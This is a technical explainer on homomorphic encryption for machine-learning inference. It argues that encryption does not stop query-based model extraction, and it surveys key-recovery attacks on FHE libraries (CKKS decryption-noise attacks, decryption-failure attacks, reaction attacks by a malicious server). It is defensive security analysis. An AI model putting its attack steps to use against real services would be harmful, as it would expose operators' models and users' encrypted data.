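# Why homomorphic encryption does not stop black-box attacks on machine-learning models

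## How a model is run on encrypted data, and who holds the key

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on ciphertexts, the scrambled form of the data. Decrypting the output gives the result of the same computation on the plaintexts. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978 but found no secure scheme. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme, which supports computations of any depth. Much current research concerns machine learning as a service. A company keeps a trained model on its own machines (the server), a customer (the client) sends in an encrypted medical image or card transaction, and the server returns an encrypted prediction that only the client can decrypt.

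Homomorphic encryption protects the client's data from the server but does much less to protect the server. The client still receives as many of the model's answers as it is willing to pay for, and these are often enough to copy the model or find an image that it misclassifies. An attack that uses only chosen inputs and the answers returned is called a black-box attack. How far encryption hinders such an attack depends on what the server computes under encryption and who holds the decryption key.

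### Computing on ciphertexts

Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes four algorithms: key generation, encryption, decryption and evaluation. Key generation produces a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message into a ciphertext, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt it. Evaluation, which ordinary encryption lacks, takes a function f and ciphertexts of some messages and produces a ciphertext of f applied to those messages, without using the secret key. Gentry compares the scheme to a locked glovebox in which a jeweller's workers can assemble a ring through the gloves, but only the jeweller can take it out. He also requires that decrypting a result take no more work than decrypting a fresh ciphertext. Otherwise the server could return the original ciphertexts with a description of f and leave the client to decrypt them and compute f itself.

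One scheme in Gentry's article, from joint work with van Dijk, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan, uses only whole numbers. It encrypts single bits, but changing the modulus from 2 to 10 lets it encrypt decimal digits, which makes it easy to follow by hand. In this example, the secret key is p = 1001, though a real key would be far longer. The client encrypts a digit by picking a small random number that ends in that digit and adding a random multiple of p. It decrypts by dividing the result by p and taking the last digit of the remainder.

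- The digit 3 becomes 23 + 7 × 1001 = 7030.
- The digit 4 becomes 14 + 5 × 1001 = 5019.
- The server adds the two ciphertexts and gets 12,049.
- The client divides 12,049 by 1001, finds the remainder 37, and reads 7.

The server has added 3 and 4 without the key. It can also apply a weight of its own, such as 2. The product 2 × 7030 = 14,060 leaves the remainder 46 and decrypts to 6. Most of a neural network's computation consists of weighted sums like these.

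The small numbers 23 and 14 are the noise. Without the random part, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone with a few of them could find the key from their common divisor. Noise grows as the server computes on the ciphertexts. Addition took it to 37. Multiplying the two ciphertexts takes it to 23 × 14 = 322, which is still below 1001, so the client correctly reads 2, the last digit of 12. Multiplying again by 5019 takes the noise to 4508, which is above 1001. The client now finds the remainder 504 and reads 4, although 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 ends in 8. The server cannot detect that decryption has failed.

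Modern schemes hide the message differently, but their noise also grows with each operation. They rely on a problem called learning with errors, which Kun (2024), an engineer at Google, explains in its simplest form. The client puts a small message m in the top bits of a 32-bit word, draws a list of random numbers a, and sends a together with a·s + m + noise, where the secret key s is a list of perhaps 800 zeros and ones. Anyone with s can subtract a·s and round the noise away. Without s, recovering the message means solving a system of linear equations that are all slightly wrong, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. In one of Kun's programs, an addition added one bit of noise and a multiplication doubled the number of noisy bits, so one multiplication and about five additions filled all the space available for noise.

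A deep network needs far more than that. For a computation of known, moderate depth, engineers can choose parameters large enough to leave room for the noise from the start. The general remedy is bootstrapping, which Gentry introduced. The server runs the decryption algorithm under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the client's secret key, and obtains a new ciphertext of the same message with the noise back at a low level. This is slow, and *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 72.6% and 82.3% of the running time in two earlier systems for ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier. Bootstrapping also needs large evaluation keys, which each client must generate and upload once. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) puts these keys at about 40 GiB for its largest examples.

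Three homomorphic encryption schemes are common in work on machine learning. BFV computes on long vectors of integers, entry by entry. CKKS computes approximately on long vectors of real or complex numbers. TFHE (also called CGGI, after its inventors) computes on single bits or small integers, normally with one value in each ciphertext.

### Activation functions and quantisation

A network applies an activation function between its weighted sums, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This is trivial on plain data, but when the data is encrypted the server cannot see a number's sign. It also cannot run one branch of a program and skip the other, because the choice would reveal something about the input. BFV and CKKS offer addition and multiplication, which can produce only polynomials, and ReLU is not a polynomial because it has a corner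 at zero.

The first systems, beginning with CryptoNets in 2016, replaced the activation with a low-degree polynomial, such as the square, for both training and inference. According to *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025), this confined them to shallow networks and very simple tasks. Later systems train with the ordinary activation and substitute a polynomial approximation only for encrypted inference. A closer approximation generally needs a higher-degree polynomial, which means more multiplications, noise and bootstrapping. Li and colleagues use a crude approximation of ReLU that is only two multiplications deep, then fine-tune the network to recover most of the lost accuracy.

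TFHE avoids the approximation. Its bootstrapping step can apply a lookup table to the encrypted value while it resets the noise, so it can compute any function of one value if the possible values are few enough to list. That is one reason to quantise, or round numbers to a small set of integers. Another is that BFV and TFHE handle integers, while trained weights are decimals. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues note in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* that Concrete-ML, a framework built on TFHE, quantises inputs, weights and all intermediate values, and that accuracy depends on how many bits remain. Quantisation also saves bandwidth. Apple rounds the numbers in its encrypted photo searches to 8 bits before encryption, partly because precision affects the size of the request. CKKS accepts decimals but introduces small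 errors. In Kun's card-fraud detector, the result loses about 2 bits of precision.

The server therefore runs a slightly different model from the one its owner trained. The difference in accuracy can be small; Njungle and colleagues kept encrypted accuracy within 1% of the plaintext figure for ResNet-20 and the smaller LeNet-5. A difference that small hardly affects a customer, and there is little reason to expect it to hinder someone copying the model.

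Speed is a larger concern. On a consumer-grade processor, their ResNet-20 took 403 seconds to classify one small photograph, and LeNet-5 took 13 seconds to classify a handwritten digit. Kun's fraud detector takes about 2 seconds on one processor thread, compared with half a millisecond without encryption. But he reports that colleagues have cut the time for a larger recommendation model to about half a second on a single graphics processor.

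### Four arrangements

The phrase "encrypted inference" covers several divisions of secrets between the parties.

| Arrangement | Holds the key | Can read the input | Can read the weights | Can read the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's key, weights in the clear at the server | Client | Client | Server | Client |
| 2. Encrypted weights on an untrusted cloud | Model owner | Whoever supplies it; the owner, if it obtains the ciphertext | Model owner | Model owner, and any client it tells |
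| 3. Trusted party holds the key for clients | Trusted party | Client; the trusted party, if it obtains the ciphertext | Server | Trusted party, and the client it tells |
| 4. Hybrid inference | Client | Client | Server | Client |

In Arrangement 1, the usual case, the server holds its weights in plaintext and only the client has the decryption key, as Njungle and colleagues state. The weights stay private only because they stay on the server. Kun sees keeping them private as the main commercial point, since a provider that cared only about the user's privacy could ship the model to the user's device. Shipping it would expose the weights to competitors and, for biometric login, would let attackers work on the production model without restriction.

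The server in arrangement 1 cannot see the output either, which is a problem for some services. For example, a server that checks an encrypted fingerprint cannot see whether the fingerprint matched. If it relies on the client to report the result, the client can lie. Kun suggests requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the client decrypted the result correctly, but this takes even more time.

In arrangement 2, the model's owner rents computing power from a cloud that it does not trust. Gentry noted that one can encrypt the description of the function as well as the data. The cloud must then multiply ciphertexts by other ciphertexts, rather than by plain numbers as in arrangement 1. Njungle and colleagues set this extension aside to focus on making client privacy practical. If the owner is also the only user, privacy is complete because only the owner can read the model and the data. If there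 are outside clients, their inputs must be under the same key as the weights before the cloud can combine them. With a single ordinary key pair, the owner could therefore decrypt any client's input that the cloud handed over.

Arrangement 3 is possible because the public and secret keys are separate. For example, a hospital group could set up a key office. Each ward encrypts patient data with the office's public key and sends it to an outside server, and the office decrypts the answers and passes them on. The wards have to trust the office, which can read all the answers and any inputs whose ciphertexts reach it, but this arrangement lets one set of evaluation keys serve every ward. If each client had its own 40 GiB of keys, a million clients would need roughly 40 petabytes of key storage.

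These three arrangements normally use FHE-only inference, in which the server evaluates the whole model on ciphertexts and returns only the final result for decryption. Arrangement 4 uses hybrid inference, in which the linear layers run under homomorphic encryption and the client and server compute the activations together by other cryptographic means. Gazelle, one of the best-known hybrid protocols, uses garbled circuits, which let two parties compute a function jointly without revealing their inputs to each other. The parties can then use the true ReLU, and the server does not need bootstrapping. However, the client must stay online and exchange messages throughout the computation, and it helps compute values that FHE-only inference keeps entirely on the server's side.

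The uses that operators have deployed are simpler than most of the research. Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, list caller identification, business information in Mail and a landmark search for photos, and report that features run on over a billion devices. In the landmark search, the phone runs the neural network unencrypted and encrypts only the resulting list of numbers, which the server compares with its database under BFV. This is arrangement 1 with a database in place of the weights. Apple's developer documentation, *URL filters*, describes a similar method for private lookups of web addresses. At Google, Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presented four encrypted models in August 2026, including the fraud detector, as demonstrations rather than products. Ali, Choi and colleagues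 (2025), in *HEIR*, knew of no publicly described production system that used anything beyond comparatively simple computations. Large language models are not yet practical to run encrypted. Kun says the best encrypted systems take seconds per token, even with hardware such as eight graphics processors.

### What an attacker can see

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows beforehand. As Chaturvedi and colleagues define the terms, an attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, while one with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access lies between the two, with the attacker knowing something about the model, typically its architecture. A client in arrangement 1 has black-box access by design, and grey-box access if the operator has published the architecture or built on a well-known one. The cloud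 in arrangement 2 knows which operations it performs, and so has a good idea of the architecture, but it cannot read the answers.

Model outputs differ in how much information they contain. Logits are the model's raw scores for all classes, while a hard label is only the name of the winning class. Some services instead return confidence scores, for all classes or for the few most probable. In a sample run of Kun's fraud detector, the client decrypts two logits, about 16.5 for "legitimate" and −16.8 for "fraud". The hard label would be just "legitimate", but the logits also show how far the transaction was from the other verdict, which is useful to anyone probing the model. An operator who wants to release only the hard label has to find the largest score under encryption, which requires a comparison and so has the same difficulty as ReLU. Kun's program picks the winning class after decryption,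 so the client has the full scores whether or not the application displays them.

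## What the security definitions promise, and to whom

Cryptographers judge encrypted inference against definitions that fix in advance what each party may learn. A client that decrypts full logits receives more information than its user sees on the screen, but the protocol has not failed, because the server agreed to return the logits. The two most important definitions are indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA) and simulation security. IND-CPA is a property of the encryption scheme and protects whoever encrypts the data. Simulation security is a property of the whole exchange and limits what the client and the server may each learn.

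### The indistinguishability game

IND-CPA takes the form of a game between a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly, and an adversary, who may be any efficient program. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, give the usual version for homomorphic encryption:

1. The challenger generates the keys. It hands the public key and the evaluation key to the adversary and keeps the secret key.
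2. The adversary chooses two messages, x₀ and x₁.
3. The challenger encrypts x₀ if a hidden bit b is 0 and x₁ if it is 1, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary computes whatever it likes and outputs a guess b′.

The adversary's advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 when b is 1 and the probability that it outputs 1 when b is 0. Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always identifying b correctly gives an advantage of 1. The scheme is IND-CPA secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer.

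The game is demanding because the adversary picks the messages. Even if a server knows that a patient's scan is one of two files it has on disk, it cannot tell which one the client sent. The game also rules out any scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, since the adversary could encrypt x₀ and compare the result with the ciphertext it received. That is why the client in the integer example drew fresh random numbers for each digit.

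The protection extends to everything the server computes from the ciphertext. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, a post from the developers of an open-source encryption library, explains that anyone with the public keys can run the evaluation algorithm, so its results give an adversary no extra power. A server can run a network of any depth on the encrypted scan without learning anything more about it. However, the game assumes messages of equal length, so the server can still see a query's size, as well as when it arrives.

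The strength of the protection is adjustable. A scheme has λ-bit security when the best known attack takes about 2^λ operations. *Pacifo*, by Li and colleagues, offers 128, 192 and 256 bits, and going from the lowest to the highest raised the time for one image from 135 to 257 seconds. The extra bits make the client's input harder to recover without the key but don't affect what the client can learn about the model.

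The IND-CPA game does not include a model. In arrangement 1, the server never encrypts its weights, and the client, who has the most reason to want them, holds the secret key. IND-CPA therefore gives the model's owner no protection against the client. In arrangement 2, the weights are encrypted like any other message, so the cloud learns nothing about their values.

### What a simulator receives

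Simulation security compares the real exchange with an imaginary one, in which the client and the server each give their input to a trusted party, called the ideal functionality. The trusted party computes the answer, gives it to the client and gives the server nothing. A protocol is secure if neither side learns more from it than it would have learned in the imaginary exchange.

The exact statement uses the notion of a party's view, which consists of its own input, its random choices and every message it receives. For a server with model M and a semi-honest client with input x, Dong, Weng and colleagues, in *Fusion*, require two efficient programs, called simulators, such that:

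- the client's view ≈ Sim_C(x, M(x))
- the server's view ≈ Sim_S(M)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart. (Dong and colleagues ask for the server's condition even when the server is malicious. Most papers on encrypted inference ask for it only when the server is semi-honest.)

The first line requires a program, Sim_C, that can forge everything the client sees during the protocol, using only the client's input x and the answer M(x). The client could run this program itself, so whatever it can work out from the real messages, it could also have worked out from x and M(x). The server's simulator receives neither x nor M(x), so the server must not learn either.

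Because the simulator is given M(x), the definition does not limit what the client may infer from M(x). Suppose a server's whole model is M(x) = 3x + 5. A client that queries 0 and 1 receives 5 and 8, which together reveal both weights. The simulator is given the same two answers and only has to simulate the ciphertexts, so the protocol meets the definition even though the client learns the whole model. The same holds for any attack that uses only queries and answers, as the next section proves.

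The definition is easy to misread as a promise that the model's weights will stay secret. The slides for *MUSE*, a secure inference protocol by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, state the goal in two ways: the client should learn only the prediction, and the client should not learn the model's weights. A simulation proof establishes the first. The second follows only to the extent that predictions do not reveal the weights, and the same slides describe attacks in which a client reconstructs a model from its predictions.

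Designers also choose which function the ideal functionality computes. For Kun's fraud detector, it is the function that returns both logits. In *Pacifo*, the client runs the first layers of the network, because they come from a public model, and encrypts the intermediate result. The server holds only the later layers, which contain about 74,600 parameters in the fastest version, compared with about 278,300 in other encrypted versions of the same network. The ideal functionality therefore computes only the later layers, and a client that deviates from the protocol can feed them any numbers, including some that no image would produce.

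### Circuit privacy

An encrypted answer contains noise and a random mask as well as the message, and both have passed through the server's computation. The client has the key, so it can remove the message and examine what remains. A scheme has circuit privacy if what remains reveals nothing about the server's function.

The integer scheme shows what happens without it. The client encrypted 3 as 23 + 7 × 1001 = 7030 and 4 as 14 + 5 × 1001 = 5019. Suppose the server holds two secret weights, 2 and 5, and returns the weighted sum 2 × 7030 + 5 × 5019 = 39,155. Dividing by 1001 gives 39 with remainder 116, and the client reads 6, the last digit of 26. That digit alone says little, since ten of the hundred possible pairs of one-digit weights produce a 6. But the client remembers the random numbers it used, and the quotient and the remainder give it two equations:

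- 7w₁ + 5w₂ = 39
- 23w₁ + 14w₂ = 116

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 5, so one query has revealed both weights, although the agreed output was a single digit.

Schemes that rely on learning with errors have the same weakness. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues show in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes* that multiplying an encryption of zero by a whole number α turns the mask a into αa and the noise e into αe. A client that kept a copy of a can then work out α without decrypting. In a deep network with several rounds of bootstrapping, the final noise depends on the weights in a much more complicated way, so solving for them would be far harder. But the returned ciphertext still depends on more than the output, which violates the definition. The simulator knows only x and M(x), so it cannot reproduce noise that depends on the weights, while a client with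 the key can measure that noise. An FHE scheme without circuit privacy therefore falls short of the ideal functionality even when everyone follows the protocol.

The standard remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds a fresh encryption of zero with a large amount of noise before replying. In the example it might add 640 + 58 × 1001 = 58,698, for a total of 97,853. The client now finds the quotient 97 and the remainder 756, and still reads 6. The weights 4 and 1 would have given the same total if the server had encrypted zero as 650 + 64 × 1001, so the client can no longer be sure which pair the server used.

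The hiding is imperfect here because the numbers are small. The noise of the weighted sum can reach 333, and the modulus leaves room for only about 660 of added noise, so a remainder near either end of the range would still rule out some weights. In general, if the original noise stays below B and the server adds random noise from a range of width B′, the client's advantage is at most roughly B/B′. To keep that below 2⁻⁴⁰, an operator must make the added noise 2⁴⁰ times as large as the noise it hides, which takes about 40 more bits of space in every ciphertext. The bound also assumes that the client encrypts correctly. A malicious client can start with far more noise than the rules allow, which raises B, so the added noise hides less.

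Circuit privacy is an additional guarantee. Li and Micciancio note that their main definitions do not include it, and that leaving it out is the most common choice in cryptography. In *Pacifo*, Li and colleagues claim simulation security against a corrupted client. In their proof, they describe the client's view as encryptions of the weights under the server's key, and argue that the client could not tell these from encryptions of zero. But in the protocol, the client receives an encrypted prediction and decrypts it. IND-CPA does not protect against someone who has the decryption key, so the proof does not cover the one ciphertext the client receives. Njungle and colleagues claim only that FHEON protects the confidentiality of the client's data.

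### Sharing decrypted results

The promise to the data owner also has gaps. In the IND-CPA game, the adversary never sees a decrypted result. This seems harmless for an exact scheme, because an adversary that knows the message m and the function f can compute f(m) itself. But CKKS, the usual scheme for neural networks, is approximate, and decryption returns the message with the noise still in it.

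Li and Micciancio showed that this noise can reveal the key. As before, a ciphertext pairs a random list a with the number b = a·s + m + e, where e is the noise. Decryption returns m + e. Anyone who has both the ciphertext and the decrypted value can subtract m + e from b to get a·s exactly. With enough of these error-free equations, they can recover the key by ordinary linear algebra.

Li and Micciancio tried this attack on the main open-source libraries that implement CKKS, including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE. The computations were typical of machine learning on encrypted data: means, variances, and polynomial approximations of the logistic and exponential functions. The attack recovered the key within seconds. This does not contradict the original security proof for CKKS, since the scheme does satisfy IND-CPA. They concluded that IND-CPA is the wrong test for an approximate scheme.

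Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition than IND-CPA, called IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The adversary may ask for encryptions of pairs of messages and for computations on the resulting ciphertexts. It may also ask for decryptions, but only where both messages of a pair lead to the same exact result, so that the exact result would not reveal which message was encrypted. It cannot submit ciphertexts of its own making. The adversary is therefore still passive, because it only watches an honest system and sees some of the output. Li and Micciancio proved that the two definitions are equivalent for exact schemes.

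Whether the attack matters depends on who sees the decrypted values. In arrangement 1, the client decrypts the results, and if it keeps them private, the server lacks the decrypted values it needs for the attack. Li and Micciancio's example is closer to arrangement 3. Several hospitals encrypt their records under one public key and upload them to a cloud, and an investigator receives a decrypted statistic. Even if the service checks that the statistic itself reveals nothing about individual patients, the noise in it may be enough to recover the secret key, and with it every hospital's records. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) also considers which applications the attack affects. Arrangement 1 can become vulnerable too if the client reports its raw decrypted scores to the server, perhaps to prove that a fingerprint matched, because the server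 then has both the ciphertexts and their decrypted values. Reporting only a yes or no avoids this.

Library developers responded quickly. According to OpenFHE, the PALISADE team added random noise to decrypted CKKS results in version 1.10.6 and shared the method with other libraries, after which the original attacks stopped working. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, by Li, Micciancio and colleagues, later gave a general way to strengthen an approximate scheme that satisfies only IND-CPA.

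The exact schemes seemed safe for a few years, until Checri and colleagues showed in 2024 that they are exact only while the noise stays small, and that an adversary can use the point of failure to measure the noise. The attack starts from an encryption of 0 and repeatedly adds the ciphertext to itself, which multiplies the noise without changing the message. In the simplest scheme, decryption fails and returns 1 once the noise reaches a quarter of the modulus q. Suppose q is 4096, so that the limit is 1024, and the unknown noise is 7. The sum of 146 copies has noise 1022 and still decrypts to 0, but adding one more copy raises the noise to 1029 and the result becomes 1. The only whole number that fits both results is 7. The adversary repeats this for many ciphertexts, adds pairs of them to find out which noises have the same sign, and solves for the key.

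Every request in this attack is legal under IND-CPA-D. The attack recovered full keys from implementations of BFV in SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo, of BGV (a close relative of BFV) in SEAL and OpenFHE, and of TFHE in TFHElib. Most recoveries took between a few minutes and a little over an hour on a laptop. The attack failed against HElib because HElib tracks the noise and does not decrypt when the level is too high. However, the attack needs many requests. A trial with a modest key of 636 numbers used about 5,400 encryptions and 150,000 decryptions, which is more results than an ordinary client would share with anyone.

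Larger parameters make failures rarer and the attack slower. In *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE*, Pelissier reran another team's attack on TFHE-rs, a widely used TFHE library, with parameters that made failures more frequent than the default. His laptop collected the roughly 20,000 failures needed in under four hours. The original team had estimated more than 300 years with the default settings. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* acknowledges, however, that tolerating a small probability of error makes the computation faster and lighter. In *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) recovered keys within ten minutes from a newer and faster family of bootstrapping methods, even when the failure probability was negligible. They also proposed a repair that adds almost no overhead, and argued that some applications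 need a definition stronger than IND-CPA-D.

Threshold decryption, which splits the decryption key among several parties, removes the single trusted key holder of arrangement 3 but increases this risk. Each party routinely sees decrypted results, and Checri and colleagues show that any one of them could recover the whole key unless the protocol floods the partial decryptions with noise. For CKKS, the noise has to be so large that it threatens the precision of the result.

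### A server that breaks the rules

IND-CPA-D still assumes that the server computes honestly. A server that returns ciphertexts of its own making can learn about the key from the client's reaction. In the simplest form of learning with errors, where the key s consists of zeros and ones and q is the modulus, the server sends back b = 0 and a list a with q/2 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. The client decrypts by computing b − a·s, which gives 0 if the first key bit is 0 and q/2 if it is 1, and reads the result as 0 or 1 respectively. If the client's behavior depends on that result, for example because it repeats the query or reports an error for only one of the two values, the server learns the first key bit. Repeating this for each position recovers an 800-bit key from 800 reactions. The server can add a fresh encryption of zero to make each forgery look like any other ciphertext.

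No homomorphic scheme can be secure against an adversary that can get arbitrary ciphertexts decrypted. The adversary can add the challenge ciphertext from the IND-CPA game to itself, ask for the decryption of the sum, and halve the result to recover the plaintext. Checri and colleagues describe FHE as trivially insecure in this situation. Protection has to come from the surrounding system. A client can avoid revealing how it reacts to decrypted results, change its keys often, or demand proof that the server computed correctly. Each key change can require gigabytes of new evaluation keys.

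Papers on encrypted inference usually assume this problem doesn't arise. In *Pacifo*, Li and colleagues adopt the semi-honest model on the grounds that deviating from the protocol makes the inference fail, "offering no benefit to either the client or the server". That is wrong for reaction attacks, in which the server wants to observe the failure. A server can also benefit more simply, by running a cheaper model to save money.

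A server can substitute a different model even under protocols designed for malicious parties, which ensure that it computes correctly on the model it puts in but do not check that this is the model it advertised. Dong and colleagues address this with a method they call mix-and-check. The client combines public samples whose correct labels it knows with several copies of each real query, shuffles the batch, and sends it through an ordinary semi-honest protocol. It then measures the model's accuracy on the public samples and checks that all copies of each real query received the same answer. To cheat unnoticed, the server would have to give the same wrong answer to every copy of some query without knowing where the copies are. With 512 queries and five copies of each, its chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Encryption helps the client here, because a server that could read the queries would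 recognise the test samples.

Mix-and-check needs large batches and public data that resembles the client's own. It also tests average accuracy, so a model that does well on the public samples but badly on a rare type of input could pass. It protects the client from the server but does not protect the server's model. Dong and colleagues assume a semi-honest client, and they had to add a separate defence from earlier work to resist model extraction.

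Zero-knowledge proofs are another way to check the server's work. Dong and colleagues report that existing schemes of this kind protect either the model or the client's input, but not both.

The definitions above do not cover side channels, which are signals such as running time, power consumption or memory access, because a party's view contains only its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. The server's running time should reveal little about an encrypted input, because the server performs the same operations whatever the input is. The client's device is more exposed, since it handles the unencrypted secret key whenever it decrypts. The server may also leak information about its model to the client, since its response time can hint at the model's size and, if the server skips zero weights, at the number of zero weights.

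The scope statement for FHEON is typical of recent systems, and clearer than most. Njungle and colleagues assume that client and server both follow the protocol but may study what they receive. They write that FHEON, like most HE-based work, "does not defend against active adversaries or side-channel attacks", and they exclude attacks on availability, such as denial of service. Assuming that both sides follow the protocol is reasonable for a hospital that buys a service from a company it has a contract with. It is harder to justify for the clients of a public service. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that there is one server but many clients, who have different incentives and can easily remain anonymous.

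### Who is protected from whom

The table below summarizes the security of FHE-only inference. "Server" means the model's owner in arrangement 1, and "cloud" means the rented machine that holds encrypted weights in arrangement 2. "Covered" means that IND-CPA is enough, provided that nobody shares decrypted results with the adversary. "Added mechanism" means that a further measure can close the gap while leaving the agreed answers essentially unchanged. "Not covered" means that the leak comes from the answers themselves, so only changing them or the model that produces them can reduce it, for example by training with differential privacy.

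Someone listening on the network cannot read the input or the output, but IND-CPA does not hide the server's function. In the integer example, an eavesdropper who saw the ciphertext 7,030 go in and 14,060 come out would know that the weight was 2. An ordinary encrypted and authenticated connection prevents this leak and also stops anyone from altering ciphertexts in transit.

Collusion between the cloud and a client is more serious. The cloud holds everyone's ciphertexts and the client receives decrypted answers, so together they have what an IND-CPA-D attack requires. More directly, the cloud can return an encrypted weight or another client's encrypted input instead of an answer, and the owner will decrypt it and pass the value to the client. To prevent this, the owner needs proof that each ciphertext is the result of the agreed computation.

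| Adversary | Input | Output | Weights | Training data | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Covered if semi-honest | Covered if semi-honest | Already has them | Already has the model, and usually the data | Added mechanism (mix-and-check or proofs) |
| Cloud | Covered if semi-honest | Covered if semi-honest | Covered if semi-honest | Covered if semi-honest | Added mechanism (proofs) |
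| Network | Covered if it only listens | Covered if it only listens | Added mechanism (secure connection) | Added mechanism (secure connection) | Added mechanism (secure connection) |
| Client | Its own | Entitled to it | From ciphertexts: added mechanism (circuit privacy). From answers: not covered | Not covered | Added mechanism (proof of decryption), if the service relies on the client's report |
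| Colluding cloud and client | Added mechanism (IND-CPA-D security and proofs) | Added mechanism (IND-CPA-D security and proofs) | From ciphertexts: added mechanism (IND-CPA-D security and proofs). From answers: not covered | Not covered | Added mechanism (proofs) |

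## Why a query attack passes through encryption unchanged

Any attack that a client can carry out by sending queries to an unencrypted prediction service also works on an encrypted service that runs the same model. The proof is a short reduction, which turns any method for attacking the unencrypted service into a method for attacking the encrypted one.

### The reduction

Let M be the function that the server really evaluates, with its polynomial activations or rounded weights. Let A be any attack that sends q queries to an unencrypted service for M and succeeds with probability s. Success may mean a working copy of the model or an image that the model misclassifies. The attack on the encrypted service, B, runs A as a subroutine:

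1. B generates its keys and sends the server the evaluation keys, as any new client does.
2. When A asks for the answer to a query x, B encrypts x and sends the ciphertext to the server.
3. The server evaluates M on the ciphertext and returns the encrypted result.
4. B decrypts the result and gives it to A.
5. After q queries A produces its output, and B outputs the same thing.

As long as every decrypted answer equals M(x), A receives exactly what the unencrypted service would have sent, so it succeeds just as often. Li and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a secure inference protocol. Real schemes occasionally decrypt incorrectly. If this happens with probability at most δ per query, the chance of any wrong answer among q queries is at most qδ, so B succeeds with probability at least s − qδ. For δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ and a million queries, the success probability falls by at most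 about one in a million.

The attacker B does little extra work, since every honest client also encrypts its inputs and decrypts the results. B follows the protocol, and clients may choose their inputs freely, so even a protocol that guards against malicious clients will answer it. Simulation security ensures that a client learns nothing beyond the answers, so B learns no more than it would from the same answers without encryption.

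The argument holds however hard the encryption is to break, because the attack relies only on correct decryption, which honest clients also need. The server cannot give wrong answers only to attackers, because it cannot tell their ciphertexts from anyone else's. It can instead evaluate a different function for every client, such as one that returns only the hard label, or one that checks under encryption whether the input resembles a real photograph and returns zeros if it does not. The reduction then applies to the new function, and B does as well as A would against an unencrypted service with the same restriction.

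The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more optimistic about cryptography. It argues that secure inference pipelines can limit the kinds and number of inputs a user may send, which would hinder attacks that need many specially made queries. Such limits can work, but they come from checks added to the pipeline, and an operator could add the same checks to an unencrypted service.

Some designers state this limit in their threat model. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system in which the client runs a public part of the network and the server evaluates the private part under encryption. Its model-extraction adversary may choose valid inputs, decrypt the results and train a copy on the class probabilities. *Gecko* treats those probabilities as intended disclosure and accepts that an attacker may be able to replicate any prediction service through ordinary queries. Its security goal is to avoid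 exposing the model any further, which is about as much as a protocol can guarantee when it returns the correct answer.

### Three queries to a linear model

Suppose the server's model is f(x) = w·x + b, with secret weights w = (3, −2) and secret constant b = 5. The client sends three queries:

- The query (0, 0) returns 5, which is b.
- The query (1, 0) returns 8, so the first weight is 8 − 5 = 3.
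- The query (0, 1) returns 3, so the second weight is 3 − 5 = −2.

The client now has the whole model. The integer scheme with the key 1001 shows what happens to the query (1, 0) under encryption. The client encrypts the 1 as 21 + 9 × 1001 = 9030 and the 0 as 10 + 6 × 1001 = 6016. The server applies its weights to the ciphertexts and adds its constant:

3 × 9030 − 2 × 6016 + 5 = 15,063

The client divides by 1001, finds the remainder 48 and reads the last digit, 8. (One-digit arithmetic cannot tell −2 from 8, because both give the same last digit for every whole-number input. Practical schemes have room for much larger numbers.)

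Suppose the server also uses noise flooding and adds the same encryption of zero as before, 58,698. The total becomes 73,761, the remainder is 688, and the client still reads 8. Flooding stops the leak in the ciphertext but does not affect the query attack. The client would also still read 8 with a longer key.

Recovering a linear model with d inputs takes d + 1 such queries. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, carries out the attack through encryption and recovers a model with four inputs and a constant using five queries. He warns more generally that someone who uses earlier answers to choose the next query can often invert the function being evaluated.

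The same arithmetic applies to the last layer of many larger systems. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning a shared model under encryption. The client computes a list of features itself, and the private part of the model is linear in those features. If the service returned logits, 769 queries would recover that part exactly. If it returned only hard labels, the estimate rises to between 12,000 and 200,000 queries. The encryption is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the service returns. Copying a deep network takes other, less simple methods and usually many more queries.

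### Who can query in each arrangement

In arrangement 1, where the client holds the key and the server holds plaintext weights, the reduction applies as written. The client performs every step of B with its own software.

In Arrangement 2, where the encrypted weights are on an untrusted cloud, either the cloud or a client could attack the model. The cloud can encrypt any input with the public key and run the model on it as often as it likes, without anyone's permission. But it cannot read the weights or the answers without the secret key, so encryption does stop it from copying the model. A client that receives readable answers can still carry out a query attack, even though the owner performs the decryption. The cloud's operator can also get readable answers by paying for an ordinary customer account.

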